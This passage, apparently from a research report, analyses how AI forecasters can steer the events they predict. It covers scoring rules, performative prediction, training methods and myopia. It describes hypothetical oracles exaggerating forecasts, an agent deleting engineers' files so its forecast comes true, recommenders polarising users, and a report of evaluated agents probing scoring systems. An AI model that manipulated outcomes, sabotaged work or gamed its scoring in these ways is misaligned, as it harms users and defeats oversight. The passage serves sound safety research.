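An oracle that maximises its score does not generally report a fixed point at all. Let the chance of the company's release be

f(p) = 0.45 + 0.25p.

If the oracle says the release is impossible, it still has a 45% chance; if the oracle says it is certain, the chance is 70%. The only fixed point is 60%, where the expected quadratic loss is 0.24. But if the oracle says 65%, the true chance rises to 61.25% and the expected loss is

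(0.65 − 0.6125)² + 0.6125 × 0.3875 = 0.23875.

The forecast is now 3.75 percentage points too high, which adds 0.0014 to the expected loss. But the event has also become slightly more predictable, which lowers the expected loss by 0.0027. The expected loss for a forecast p is 0.5p² − 0.65p + 0.45, which is lowest at p = 0.65. Under the logarithmic rule, the best forecast is almost the same, about 64.6%.

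The oracle gains little and misreports only slightly because it has little influence. If instead f(p) = 0.24 + 0.6p, the only fixed point is still 60% and the honest loss is still 0.24, but the oracle does best by announcing that the release is certain. The true chance is then 84%, and the expected loss is 0.16. For any straight line with a slope above one half, either 0% or 100% is the best forecast under the quadratic rule. Neither is ever best under the logarithmic rule, because a certain forecast that turns out wrong incurs an infinite loss. In this case, though, the best forecast under that rule is still about 90%, which would make the true chance 78%.

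All of this gain comes from a single question, so an oracle that took no interest in later questions could still seek it.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper scoring rule avoids the problem in general. For any such rule and any fixed point at which no outcome is certain or impossible, there is a reaction f that has that point as its only fixed point, yet some other forecast scores better. The reaction can even dampen the forecast's influence, so that any change in the forecast produces a smaller change in the outcome probabilities.

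Their proof starts from a world in which forecasting any probability p makes the event's probability exactly p, so f(p) = p. The oracle can pick any probability there, and since some score better than others, it prefers one of those to the given fixed point. The proof then supposes that the event's probability is pulled very slightly towards the given point, which becomes the only fixed point. The oracle's preferred forecast no longer quite matches the event's probability, but if the pull is small enough, the forecast's score changes by less than its advantage over the fixed point, so the oracle still prefers it.

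This might be a rare coincidence, but a second theorem shows that honesty is the coincidence. If nature draws f at random from a suitably smooth family, the probability that the best forecast is also a fixed point, with every outcome still possible, is zero. The quadratic rule shows why. For a yes-or-no event, a best forecast strictly between 0 and 1 must satisfy

p − f(p) = f′(p)(p − ½),

where f′(p) is the slope of f at p. The left side is the forecast's error. It disappears only if the slope is zero, so that small changes in the forecast have no effect, or if the forecast is exactly 50%. When the slope is positive the oracle exaggerates, reporting something further from 50% than the truth. When it is negative, as with the traffic jam, the oracle understates its confidence, since a milder warning leaves the likely outcome likelier.

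These results developed from a forum post, *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*. A commenter on the post thought the same trade-off might explain why people tend to be overconfident. If confidence improves the chance of success, the most useful level of confidence is higher than the accurate one.

### Limits on the dishonesty

The size of the error has a limit. For a general scoring rule, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the distance between the best forecast and the truth is at most

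influence × steepness ÷ curvature.

Influence is the most that f moves per unit of change in the forecast. Steepness is how fast the graph of the honest score rises at the forecast, and curvature is how sharply it bends there. A steep graph means a large reward for making the event more predictable, while a sharp bend means a large penalty for misreporting. For a yes-or-no event under the quadratic rule, the limit on the oracle's error is the influence times the distance of the forecast from 50%. In the example this is 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375, which is exactly the error the oracle makes. When the influence is below 1, a related bound limits how far the forecast can be from the fixed point. In the example this bound is 0.05, which is exactly how far away the forecast is.

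Whatever the forecast, its error is at most half the influence under the quadratic rule and at most about 0.22 times the influence under the logarithmic rule. This smaller maximum error is a point in favour of the logarithmic rule, though when an event is nearly certain, a small error in probability can be a large error in the odds.

The limit depends on the scoring rule. For yes-or-no questions, designers can choose a rule that keeps the error as small as they like, provided they know the most influence a forecast could have. An earlier paper on binary predictions also found rules that prevent manipulation, but only for particular forms of influence.

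But such a rule has to penalize the same mistake very differently at different probabilities. In the rule that Oesterheld and colleagues construct, the reward for accuracy grows exponentially with the forecast probability. For a maximum influence of 1 and a permitted distance of 0.01, a small mistake at a probability of two thirds is penalized over 100,000 times as heavily as the same mistake at one half. A system trained on this rule might learn to forecast well near two thirds and badly near one half. Nobody would pay a human expert on such a scale. The paper also proves that every rule with a comparably strong guarantee is uneven in this way.

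Even an uneven rule fails when there are three or more outcomes. Suppose the product may come out on time, come out late, or be cancelled. An oracle might misstate the balance between two of these outcomes and provoke a reaction that makes the overall result more predictable. Under any rule the designers choose, some misstatement of this kind can raise the oracle's score by more than the inaccuracy lowers it. When the oracle's influence is weak, the smallest error the designers can guarantee is therefore proportional to that influence.

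In simple simulated worlds with yes-or-no events, a straight-line f and the quadratic rule, the worst errors reached the theoretical limit for every slope up to one half. For steeper slopes, the worst error fell because a forecast cannot go below 0% or above 100%, and because f comes closer to making every forecast true.

They then generated 1,000 random worlds with five possible outcomes and were able to calculate the best forecast within two minutes in 948 of them. The distance between that forecast and the truth averaged 0.10, roughly the effect of moving 7 percentage points of probability from one outcome to another. In a quarter of the worlds it was above 0.138. The error depended somewhat more on where the fixed point lay than on how strong the oracle's influence was, and it was larger when the fixed point heavily favoured some outcomes over others. The simulations involved no trained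 AI system, and nobody knows whether real reactions resemble random ones, so the averages are only a rough guide.

### Learners that settle on an honest forecast

A different kind of forecaster reaches the fixed point without searching for it. Suppose the company launches many similar products, and a simple learner forecasts each one using the success rate it observed after its previous forecast. With f(p) = 0.45 + 0.25p and a first forecast of 50%, 57.5% of the launches succeed. The learner then forecasts 57.5% and observes 59.4%, then forecasts 59.4% and observes 59.8%. Its forecasts approach 60%, with the remaining gap shrinking to a quarter of its size at each step, even though it never tests a different forecast, such as 65%, to see the effect.

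Perdomo and colleagues named the two results in *Performative prediction* (2020), a paper on statistical models whose use changes the data they are meant to predict. For example, a poor credit score raises the cost of borrowing and so makes default more likely. In their terms, the 65% forecast is performatively optimal because it gives the lowest loss when the forecast's effect on the outcome is taken into account. The 60% forecast is performatively stable, meaning that it is the best forecast for the world it has produced, if that world is held fixed. For a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points.

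The difference shows up in the derivative of the expected quadratic loss, which has two parts:

2(p − f(p)) + f′(p)(1 − 2p).

The first part is the effect on the loss of changing the forecast while the event's probability stays the same, and the second is the effect of changing that probability. At 60% the first part is zero and the second is −0.05, so the loss falls if the oracle raises its forecast. At 65% the two parts are 0.075 and −0.075, so they cancel.

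A stop-gradient is an instruction in machine-learning software to treat a quantity as a constant when calculating a derivative. Applying it to f(p) removes the second part of the derivative. The remaining part is zero only when p = f(p), so it does not push away a learner that has reached a fixed point.

Developers can get the same effect without writing the instruction if they publish a forecast, record the outcome and adjust the forecast to fit it. This procedure treats the outcome as given, and Oesterheld and colleagues show that its average adjustment is exactly the stop-gradient one. A method that compares the total scores earned by different forecasts would keep the second part and eventually reach 65%.

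Philosophers make a similar distinction between theories of rational belief. An oracle that judges each forecast by what it would expect to be true if it made that forecast will choose the performatively optimal one. If it instead takes the event's probability as given while it deliberates, and revises its forecast to match, it can stop only at a fixed point, where the forecast equals the probability the event has once the forecast is made.

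Neither the learner nor this second oracle is guaranteed to reach a fixed point. If f(p) = 1 − p, the only fixed point is 50%, but a learner that starts at 30% moves to 70%, then back to 30%, and keeps alternating. Smaller steps would bring it to 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under the quadratic rule, a learner taking small steps converges to a fixed point if it starts close enough and the influence at that point is less than 1.

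When there are several fixed points, the one a learner reaches depends on where it starts. In the bank example, a learner that starts by forecasting a 59% chance of a run drifts down to 10%, and one that starts at 61% drifts up to 90%. Under the quadratic rule, a score-maximising oracle does best by forecasting that a run is certain. That forecast makes the true chance of a run 94.6% and the expected loss 0.054, compared with 0.09 for an honest forecast of 10% or 90%. So the learner might ruin the bank by accident, but the score-maximiser would always give a forecast that probably ruins it. Oesterheld and colleagues think the learner is probably safer, because its forecasts are honest and it does not select among fixed points for any purpose. They add that a trained system might still come to pursue something other than what its training rewarded.

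### Errors that leave no trace

Once a learner has reached a fixed point, its forecasts come true and produce no error signal, so neither people nor machines have reason to look for the mistake behind them. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, consider this the distinctive fault of self-fulfilling prophecies, apart from any harm in the outcome.

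One of their cases is an experiment that Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson described in 1968. The researchers told teachers at an elementary school that about a fifth of their pupils had done well on a test of intellectual "blooming" and would make remarkable progress, but they had picked these children at random. Eight months later the chosen children had gained significantly more in IQ than the others, although reviewers have since warned against overstating such effects. A teacher who checked the forecast against the results would have concluded that the test worked.

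A forecast can seem to come true without changing the event it predicts, as predictive policing shows. A program predicts that one district will have a lot of crime, the police send more patrols there, and the patrols record more crime than they otherwise would have. The records then match the prediction even if the district had no more crime than others. If the program learns from those records, it will predict high crime there again, and the police will send the patrols back.

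An oracle that gave only honest forecasts could do the same kind of damage and still have an excellent record of accuracy. To detect the damage, someone would have to compare the oracle's fixed point with the alternatives, including what would have happened had nobody read the forecast, and accuracy scores don't measure those. Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025), in *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions*, argue that such predictions put new responsibilities on the people who build, use and regulate predictive systems, and that researchers on the ethics of algorithms, who have written much about bias and fairness, have given them little attention.

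## Which training methods reward steering

Training adjusts a predictor towards whatever earned better scores. A method therefore rewards steering if, during training, an answer that changes the world can score better than one that doesn't. The change has to happen before the developers compute the score, and the adjustment has to credit the answer with the improvement. A predictor whose training never rewarded steering might still steer later, because its learned goal can differ from the training objective.

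### Records of the past

In supervised learning, developers collect past cases with known outcomes, show the predictor what people knew beforehand, and adjust it so that its forecasts come closer to what happened. With a file of 1,000 past product launches, the predictor minimises

(p₁ − x₁)² + (p₂ − x₂)² + … + (p₁₀₀₀ − x₁₀₀₀)²,

where each x is a recorded outcome and therefore a constant. Changing the forecast for the twelfth launch changes the twelfth term and nothing else, so no forecast can make an event more predictable. Exaggeration only costs accuracy.

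The predictor can still learn about influence from the file. If the file includes bank runs that followed published warnings, the predictor may learn that warnings help to cause runs, since other people's warnings are useful evidence for predicting them. It then has a model of how forecasts change events, although training never rewarded it for using that model to steer them.

Once people read its answers, the predictor is in a situation its training did not cover. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* points out that historical data contain no case in which the predictor's own answer affected the outcome. One predictor might forecast what will happen given its answer, and another what would happen if it gave none. A third might expect people to consult some oracle without recognising that oracle as itself. All three would get the same training score, so training on historical data cannot select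 between them.

### Predicting existing text

Pretraining, the first stage in building a language model, is supervised learning on a huge scale. The model reads a document one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and at each position it gives a probability to every possible next token. For a document x₁, x₂, …, xₙ the loss is

−ln p(x₁) − ln p(x₂ | x₁) − … − ln p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁),

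which is the logarithmic loss added up over all the positions. After each prediction the model receives the token that the document really contains, whatever it predicted.

Suppose that 60% of the documents with a certain opening list the days of the week, so they continue with "Monday" and then "Tuesday". The other 40% continue with "Yesterday" and then any of a hundred equally common words. A model that outputs these probabilities has an expected loss of 0.673 on the first word. Its loss on the second word is zero after "Monday" and 4.605 after "Yesterday", which averages 1.842, so its total expected loss is 2.515.

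The model might instead favour the easy continuation by giving "Monday" a probability of 95%. Its expected loss on the first word then rises to 1.229. Its expected loss on the second word stays at 1.842, because 40% of the documents still contain "Yesterday". The total becomes 3.071.

The result would be different if the developers let the model write the first word itself, let the second follow by the same rule, and scored its predictions of both. A model that wrote "Monday" 95% of the time would then have a loss of only 0.429, and one that always wrote "Monday" would have a loss of zero. Pretraining does not reward this because the model's predictions do not determine which word comes next.

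However, pretraining does reward a model for preparing early for later predictions. Current language models are transformers, which compute a series of intermediate results at each position in the text. Later positions can use the results from earlier ones through connections called attention. To decide how to adjust the model, the training algorithm calculates how a small change in each internal number would alter the total loss, and this calculation runs backwards through the attention connections. Training therefore adjusts the computation at one position partly to improve predictions much later in the text.

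The forum post *How LLMs are and are not myopic* gives the example of a text that mentions the Eiffel Tower. The model starts to retrieve facts such as the tower's location as soon as the name appears, although the next word is almost certainly "is" and the location matters only later. Since a model can do only a limited amount of computation at each position, training may even make it slightly worse at predicting the next word so that it predicts later words better.

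This help passes only through the intermediate results, never through the predicted words. A commenter on the post illustrates the difference with two linked components. The first has to give the tenth Fibonacci number, 55, and the second has to give the eleventh, 89. Each Fibonacci number is the sum of the two before it, so the first component could help a weaker partner by answering 55.0000000000034, which hides the ninth number, 34, far down the decimals. But in training the second component reads the true 55 from the data, so the trick gains nothing and makes the first answer less accurate.

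Developers can block the early preparation by placing stop-gradients in the attention connections. The post describes informal experiments with four ordinary transformers and four with stop-gradients, ranging from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The stop-gradients reduced accuracy slightly in the smallest model and more in the larger ones, although the post gives no figures and warns against treating this as strong evidence. Preventing steering doesn't require blocking this preparation, because it doesn't make the text any easier to predict.

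### Text that models wrote

Pretraining text increasingly comes from language models or from people responding to them. The documents are still fixed within a single training run, so the calculation above holds. But one version's answers can help determine the text the next version trains on.

Suppose human writers use an easy phrase at a rate h, and a fraction m of the next training set comes from the current model. People post its clearer outputs slightly more often, which adds d to the rate at which the phrase appears in the model's share. If each version learns the overall rate exactly, the rate settles at

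h + md/(1 − m).

With d equal to 2 percentage points, the phrase ends up 2 points more common than among human writers if half the text comes from models, and 18 points more common if 90% does. No version earned a better score by writing text that was easy to predict. The drift would be rewarded only if something selected versions by how predictable they had made the text. The direction of the drift is also an assumption, since people might prefer to post the model's more surprising outputs.

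Model-written text creates a further difficulty because a model may have to predict the words of a model very like itself. The right prediction then depends on its own habits, and the post says it is not at all clear what such a model should output. Its writer also reports from experience that larger models often become aware that they are generating text. Commenters doubted this and asked for a reproducible demonstration. One commenter reported the same experience but was not allowed to share the outputs.

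Developers could also directly introduce a reward for steering. In the commenter's example, the two components share an earlier stage that interprets the question. If the second component received the first one's answer instead of the true one, and gradients passed back through that answer, training would push the shared stage to make the first component give answers that helped the second. Blocking the gradients at that answer, with a stop-gradient, would prevent this.

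### Reinforcement learning on settled questions

In reinforcement learning, a system tries answers or actions, each attempt earns a reward, and an algorithm makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. Unlike fitting a forecast to an outcome, this can reinforce an answer for any effect that raises its reward, including an effect on the event being predicted. If the developers already know the outcome, the answer can't affect the event, so training can't reinforce it for doing so.

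Several recent AI forecasters learned from questions of this kind. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 resolved questions from Polymarket, an online prediction market, and later added 100,000 computer-generated questions. The model received each question with news headlines from before a chosen date and gave a probability, and its reward was the negative of the quadratic loss. It trained on each question once, in chronological order, and had no tools. On 1,265 later questions, its best version had an average loss of 0.190, compared with 0.202 for OpenAI's o1 and 0.151 for the market's prices.

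One of the tested algorithms, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), draws several answers to the same question and compares each reward with the group's average. The standard form also divides the difference by the spread of the rewards, which shrinks the penalty for rare large mistakes. Without extra safeguards, 39.3% of forecasts from the model trained with the standard form were below 10% or above 90%, and removing the division cut this to 7.9%. The events were already over, so the model could not have steered them. Exaggerated forecasts alone are therefore not evidence of steering, though steering can also produce them.

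Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, added tools that let their model search the web, open pages, consult old versions of Wikipedia and retrieve financial data before it answers. The tools can't change a settled event, but they can reveal its outcome, and a model that found the result in a later news story would score very well without forecasting anything. Three layers of filtering therefore remove material from after each question's cutoff date.

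Here the reward encourages the model to gather information, but only up to a point. Attempted searches fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per question during training, while the forecasts became better calibrated. The system allowed only three search calls and ten turns, so the result is weak evidence about a system that could acquire computers or money.

A model also gains nothing by refusing difficult questions. The reward is 1 minus the quadratic loss, so an honest forecaster expects at least 0.75 on any question. A model that submits no answer gets 0.55.

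Other recent projects also give their models sources to read. Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, supplied either a tool for reading Wikipedia revisions or summaries of the news. *Curating the Future* describes a forecaster that was trained on questions made from past news reports and could search a stored collection of articles. Many successful forecasting systems have had no forecasting training. According to Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, the most successful approach in forecasting tournaments has been to pair an ordinary language model, such as GPT-5, with a separate system that collects relevant information.

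Some developers reward the research process instead of, or as well as, the outcome. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) notes that a lucky guess may turn out correct and a well-supported forecast wrong, and describes systems that earn points for meeting written criteria. A model can't raise this kind of score by changing the event, but it can by impressing the grader. Turtel and colleagues trained mainly on outcomes, but they also used an automatic check that could subtract points for gibberish and add some for a good explanation. A model could gain the points for explanation by writing more persuasively, without changing its forecast.

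### Learning from live outcomes

At least one recent system learns by forecasting events that have not yet happened. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained three small language models on questions due to resolve the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas would fall within a two-degree range. Each evening the model had to search the web at least once before giving a probability. The system stored the forecast, looked up the outcome the following evening, and adjusted the model according to the forecast's quadratic loss. It used 500 questions a day and discarded those without an available outcome, which averaged about 36% over five days. Over eight days of training, the models' forecasts generally became more accurate and better calibrated.

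A forecast could in principle affect the outcome, which comes after it. That is very unlikely in this system, because the training process stores the forecasts without publishing them and the forecaster's only tool is a search engine. Han and colleagues discuss prediction markets and delayed outcomes as limitations, but they don't discuss whether forecasts could influence events. The omission is reasonable for unread forecasts of the weather in Dallas, but it would matter if a forecaster with many readers were trained the same way.

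Whether live training would then reward steering depends on how it adjusts the model. In the earlier launch example, with f(p) = 0.45 + 0.25p, fitting forecasts to recorded outcomes led to the honest forecast of 60%, while comparing total scores led to 65%.

GRPO can behave more like the first learner, although it is a form of reinforcement learning. Han and colleagues draw four answers to each question and grade them against the same outcome. Suppose the company reads only one of the four, a forecast of 65%, while the other three say 60%. The chance of a release becomes 61.25%, so the published forecast has an expected loss of 0.2388 and the unread ones 0.2375. Publishing 65% makes the event more predictable, but that lowers the expected loss of all four answers, and the unread ones are closer to the actual chance. Training therefore pushes the model back towards 60%.

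An algorithm that compared the published answer's loss with the usual loss on such questions, 0.24, would favour 65% instead. Turtel and colleagues also tried a method called ReMax, which subtracts a learned estimate of the expected reward. It could have this effect on live questions, but it made no difference on the settled questions they used.

Group comparison no longer protects against steering when a published forecast influences the outcome strongly enough. With the steeper reaction f(p) = 0.24 + 0.6p, a published forecast of 100% has an expected loss of 0.16, against 0.192 for three unread forecasts of 60%. When the reaction is linear, a published forecast can beat honest unread ones only if the slope is above one half.

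Group comparison also doesn't prevent steering when the model has tools that can change events. One attempt might delete a file the engineers need, cut the chance of a release to 5%, and forecast 5%. Its expected loss would be 0.0475, while attempts that left the file alone and forecast 60% would have an expected loss of 0.35 because their forecasts didn't account for the sabotage. Training would strongly reinforce the sabotage even though the score covers only one question.

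The forecasting tools that Afifi, Han and Levy describe retrieve information and have no function for changing anything outside them. General-purpose AI agents can have much wider access. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents under evaluation had acted on outside systems, apparently to learn how the evaluation scored them.

### Learners rewarded for predictability

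Researchers have built systems that earn their reward by making the world predictable. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, short for surprise minimising reinforcement learning, gave simulated agents the reward

ln p(s),

where s is the situation the agent has just reached and p is a simple statistical model of the situations it has met so far in the episode. This is the logarithmic score of a crude forecaster. The agent's actions do not improve the forecaster's method, so to raise the score they have to bring about situations that the statistics already make likely. An episode here is one run of a game or simulation, with many steps.

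In the puzzle game Tetris, falling blocks pile up in new patterns unless the player completes rows. The agent learned to play almost perfectly and stopped losing, although its reward did not include points or survival. In two versions of the shooting game Doom, it learned to avoid fireballs. A simulated humanoid learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff and to stay on a pedestal while random forces and thrown objects disturbed it. Agents rewarded for novelty instead left messier Tetris boards and jumped off the cliff.

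The agents could also accept surprise now to avoid more later. In a maze with pursuing enemies, the exit doors moved between episodes, so looking for them was more surprising at first than staying put. An agent given an added bonus for visiting new places learned to search for the doors and reach a safe room. Without the bonus, it did not explore enough to find the room.

In another Tetris experiment, Berseth and colleagues loaded the statistical model with a checkerboard pattern at the start, and the agent arranged its blocks to match the pattern. In the other experiments, the order that agents produced was useful mainly because disorder hurts performance in the chosen games. Berseth and colleagues note that in a calmer environment, an agent may find an uninteresting way to avoid surprise. An agent can also fail to avoid surprise. By their estimate, one playing the Atari game River Raid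 met more varied situations than an agent that pressed buttons at random.

*Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) reports that adding the same reward, with a small weight, to the normal reward in a simulated energy-management task made energy use more consistent.

These experiments show that ordinary reinforcement learning can teach an agent to make its surroundings more predictable when the agent can act and the reward includes predictability. They leave open whether a system trained to answer questions accurately would look for such actions, because the agents answered no questions and could raise their scores only by making their surroundings more predictable.

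### Rewards that add up over many questions

Recommender systems, which choose posts or videos for people, are the widely used systems most like Bostrom's oracle, which has an incentive to make its questions easier. Each recommendation depends on a prediction of what the user will click. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a system rewarded for clicks over a long period may learn to change its users to make them more predictable. A recommender could also raise its score by attracting more users who are easy to please.

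Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, tested whether a learner would find such a strategy. The learner made 30 recommendations per episode, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and received rewards for clicks. They programmed the simulated users to become more attached to their own side after seeing posts from the other side. The learner could see how often each source had earned a click but not the user's preferences. It used Q-learning, which estimates from experience the total reward that tends to follow each choice in each situation.

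With left-wing users, it first showed centrist and left-wing posts to find out what they liked. It then showed mostly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked, and spent the second half of the episode on left-wing posts, which they now clicked more often. It used the reverse strategy on right-wing users and neither strategy on centrists, since its choices hardly affected them. It behaved the same way with users it had not encountered in training.

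Showing a user posts they are less likely to click can increase total clicks over time. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking a right-wing one, so each right-wing post shown instead of a left-wing one loses 0.3 expected clicks. Suppose eight right-wing posts raised the user's chance of clicking a left-wing post to 75%, the highest the simulation allowed. The eight posts would lose 2.4 expected clicks, and each later left-wing post would gain 0.35, so seven later posts would make up the loss. A system that counted only the next click would keep showing left-wing posts.

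The learner had no explicit theory of polarisation, but training reinforced the strategy because it tended to earn more reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a recommender exploits "user tampering" if it makes a choice that the same training would not have produced in a world where recommendations could not change users. This definition separates steering users from learning what they like.

The simulation is weak evidence about real recommenders. Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that it is highly abstracted, and they built the polarising effect into it. They also found that a simple rule earned similar rewards by recommending ten posts at random and then staying with the most successful source. The learner kept choosing the polarising strategy when they retrained it, but apparently gained little from doing so.

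Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, used a different model of how preferences change. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning for long-term engagement drove a group of simulated users towards a single set of preferences. One that considered only immediate engagement did the same to a lesser degree. Under random recommendations, preferences stayed more diffuse and drifted in the opposite direction. On a measure of unwanted change, the long-term recommender did 35% worse than the short-term one, which did 40% worse than a recommender penalised for changing preferences.

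Neither simulation rewarded predictability. A user whose chance of clicking rises from 40% to 75% becomes somewhat more predictable, and the expected quadratic loss of an honest forecast falls from 0.24 to 0.19. A user who clicks only 5% of the time is far more predictable, with a loss of 0.0475, but produces very little reward for a system rewarded for clicks. The simulations therefore support the claim that long-term rewards can favour changing people, but they support Russell's more specific claim about predictability only where predictable users also click often.

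Evidence from real users covers only parts of the process. Kasirzadeh and Evans cite a 2018 field study by Christopher Bail and colleagues, which found that seeing opposing views on social media can increase polarisation. Carroll and colleagues cite studies in which changing what people saw online affected their behaviour, mood or beliefs. They also report that companies have improved real recommenders with reinforcement learning, but engagement could rise through either better matching or manipulation. In 2022 they wrote that the extent of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured".

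### Methods compared

The table shows whether each training method rewards a predictor for using each of the five channels.

| Training method | Changing the event through the answer | Changing later questions | Changing the event by other acts | Gathering resources or information | Interfering with the scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning on past data | No | No | No | No | No |
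| Pretraining on existing text | No | No | No | No, though it rewards early preparation | No |
| Pretraining on model-written text | Not within one run; later versions may drift | Not within one run; later versions may drift | No | No | No |
| Continual learning that fits forecasts to live outcomes | No, but it can settle on a self-fulfilling forecast | No | No | No | No, but it can learn from records its forecasts have distorted |
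| Reinforcement learning on one settled question | No | No | No | Yes, if it has tools | Yes, if it can influence the judge or reach the scoring system |
| Reinforcement learning on one live question | Yes, if people act on the answer; group comparison removes the reward when influence is weak | No | Yes, if its tools can affect the event | Yes, if it has tools | Yes, if it can influence the judge or reach the scoring system |
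| Reinforcement learning across many live questions | Yes, if people act on the answers | Yes, if answers affect what people ask or do next | Yes, if its tools can affect events | Yes, including for use on later questions | Yes, if it can influence the judge or reach the scoring system |

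## What myopia removes

An oracle benefits from steering the world only if doing so improves the scores it is trying to maximize. If it is trying to maximize only the accuracy of its current answer, it gains nothing from making later questions easier, however intelligent it is and however well it understands its users.

Many of the most worrying plans require patience. An oracle might spend a year telling its users what they want to hear, losing some accuracy to win their trust, and only then use its influence. A myopic oracle would count the lost accuracy but not the later benefit, so it would have no reason to begin. *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, by Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, describes myopic systems as much safer because they have no motive to accept a worse result in one episode for the sake of a later one.

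A myopic oracle can still steer events, but only in ways that improve its score on the current question before that question resolves. If it can only print answers, it can influence events only through the people who read them. Hudson and Treutlein conjecture that self-fulfilling forecasts will usually look acceptable to those people, because someone who learns that his planned action will turn out badly for him can choose not to take it. They admit exceptions, such as a forecast of falling share prices, which can make it sensible for each investor to sell even though all of them would be better off if nobody did. They conclude that myopia is quite likely necessary for a safe oracle and may be close to sufficient, depending on how dangerous self-fulfilling forecasts are.

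A myopic oracle can still know exactly what it is and how people would react to each possible answer, as long as it gives no weight to what happens after the question resolves. Byrnes's self-unaware oracle, by contrast, had to lack any concept of itself, which nobody knew how to arrange.

### Four kinds of short-sightedness

The word "myopia" covers several properties. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* separates not thinking about the future, not valuing it, and ignoring the consequences of one's choices. An oracle that takes several steps to answer a question needs a further distinction, between later steps and later episodes. That makes four:

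- A cognitively myopic system does not think about the future at all.
- A step-myopic system gives no weight to anything after its current step, which might be one web search or one answer.
- An episodically myopic system gives no weight to anything after the present question resolves.
- A consequence-blind system, as before, ignores every effect of its answer.

In this section, "myopic" without a qualifier means episodically myopic.

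Cognitive myopia would prevent all deliberate steering, because the system could not predict the effects of its answers. It would also make the system nearly useless as a forecaster. To judge whether a company will release its product by the end of June, for example, an oracle has to think about what the company will do in April and May.

Predicting the next word can require looking ahead. A language model predicting the next move in the record of a chess game does better if it works out how the opponent would reply several moves later, and it doesn't need a preference about who wins to do this. Pretraining therefore doesn't produce cognitive myopia, but it is consequence-blind, because the model's predictions cannot alter the text it trains on.

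The table shows which of the five channels each property closes.

| Property | Changing the event through the answer | Changing later questions | Changing the event by other acts | Gathering resources or information | Interfering with the scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive myopia | Closed to deliberate use | Closed to deliberate use | Closed to deliberate use | Closed to deliberate use | Closed to deliberate use |
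| Step myopia | Open | Closed | Closed, unless the act and the answer share a step | Closed, including ordinary research | Open within a single step |
| Episodic myopia | Open | Closed | Open until the question resolves | Open for the present question, closed for later ones | Open |
| Consequence-blindness | Closed | Closed | Closed only if the blindness covers acts as well as answers | Closed only if the blindness covers acts as well as answers | Closed if the interference works through the answer |

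A strictly step-myopic oracle would never look anything up, because a search brings no reward until the oracle answers. Episodic myopia allows research but doesn't limit how much the oracle does. In Bostrom's Riemann example, the AI has only one question to settle, yet it still takes over the solar system to use as computing hardware.

Hudson and Treutlein also distinguish two goals an oracle could have within one episode. It could aim for the best expected score at the moment it answers, or for the best score once the question has resolved. Suppose it forecasts that the product will be late and later gets a chance to delete a file the engineers need. Only an oracle with the second goal has a reason to delete the file. Both goals fit training data in which no such chance arises.

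Consequence-blindness closes the most channels, but an oracle with a search engine can't be completely consequence-blind, because it has to choose its searches based on the results it expects.

### How small a weight is small enough

An oracle might care only slightly about later questions. Suppose it thinks an event has about a 72% chance. If it says so, its expected quadratic loss is 0.20, and its users will next ask about something with a 60% chance, for an expected loss of 0.24. If it instead announces 82%, they will turn to an easier question, about something with roughly a 95% chance, for an expected loss of about 0.05. The exaggeration adds 0.01 to the expected loss on the present question.

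Let w be the weight that the oracle gives to the next question. Its total expected loss is

0.20 + 0.24w if it is honest, and 0.21 + 0.05w if it steers.

Steering gives the lower total when 0.19w is greater than 0.01, that is, when w is above about 0.053. An oracle that counted both questions equally would steer, since its total would fall from 0.44 to 0.26. An oracle with a weight of 0.01 would be honest, since its total would be 0.2024 with honesty and 0.2105 with steering. With a weight of zero, the easier question doesn't affect the total, so exaggerating only makes the oracle's answer less accurate.

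A weight of 0.01 isn't reliably safe, though. If the same exaggeration made 20 later questions easier and the oracle gave each a weight of 0.01, steering would gain 0.038 and lose 0.01. An oracle whose answers shape what thousands of people ask next could have a reason to steer even at a much lower weight.

Smaller exaggerations are also disproportionately cheap. Under the quadratic loss, misreporting by ten points costs 0.01, but misreporting by one point costs only 0.0001. Suppose the next question becomes easier in proportion to the exaggeration instead of all at once, so that an exaggeration of d lowers the next loss by 1.9d, up to the full ten points. The oracle's total then changes by

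d² − 1.9wd,

which is lowest at d = 0.95w. With a weight of 0.01, the best exaggeration is about one percentage point. Reducing the weight shrinks the distortion in proportion but eliminates it only at zero.

An oracle that gives its later scores zero weight is indifferent between two answers that score equally well now. In the bank example, honest forecasts of a 10% and a 90% chance of a run had the same expected loss under the quadratic rule. If an oracle used its later scores only to break ties, it would choose between the safe bank and the ruined one according to which led to easier questions. Hudson and Treutlein mention such an oracle but think it unlikely, because it is hard to see how training would produce a system that considered later questions only to break ties.

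### Resets and discount rates

In their 2012 paper, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom proposed resetting the oracle after each answer, an idea they credited to the philosopher Toby Ord. The oracle then remembers nothing of earlier conversations, so it cannot learn from them how its users react or carry out a plan that depends on remembering earlier stages.

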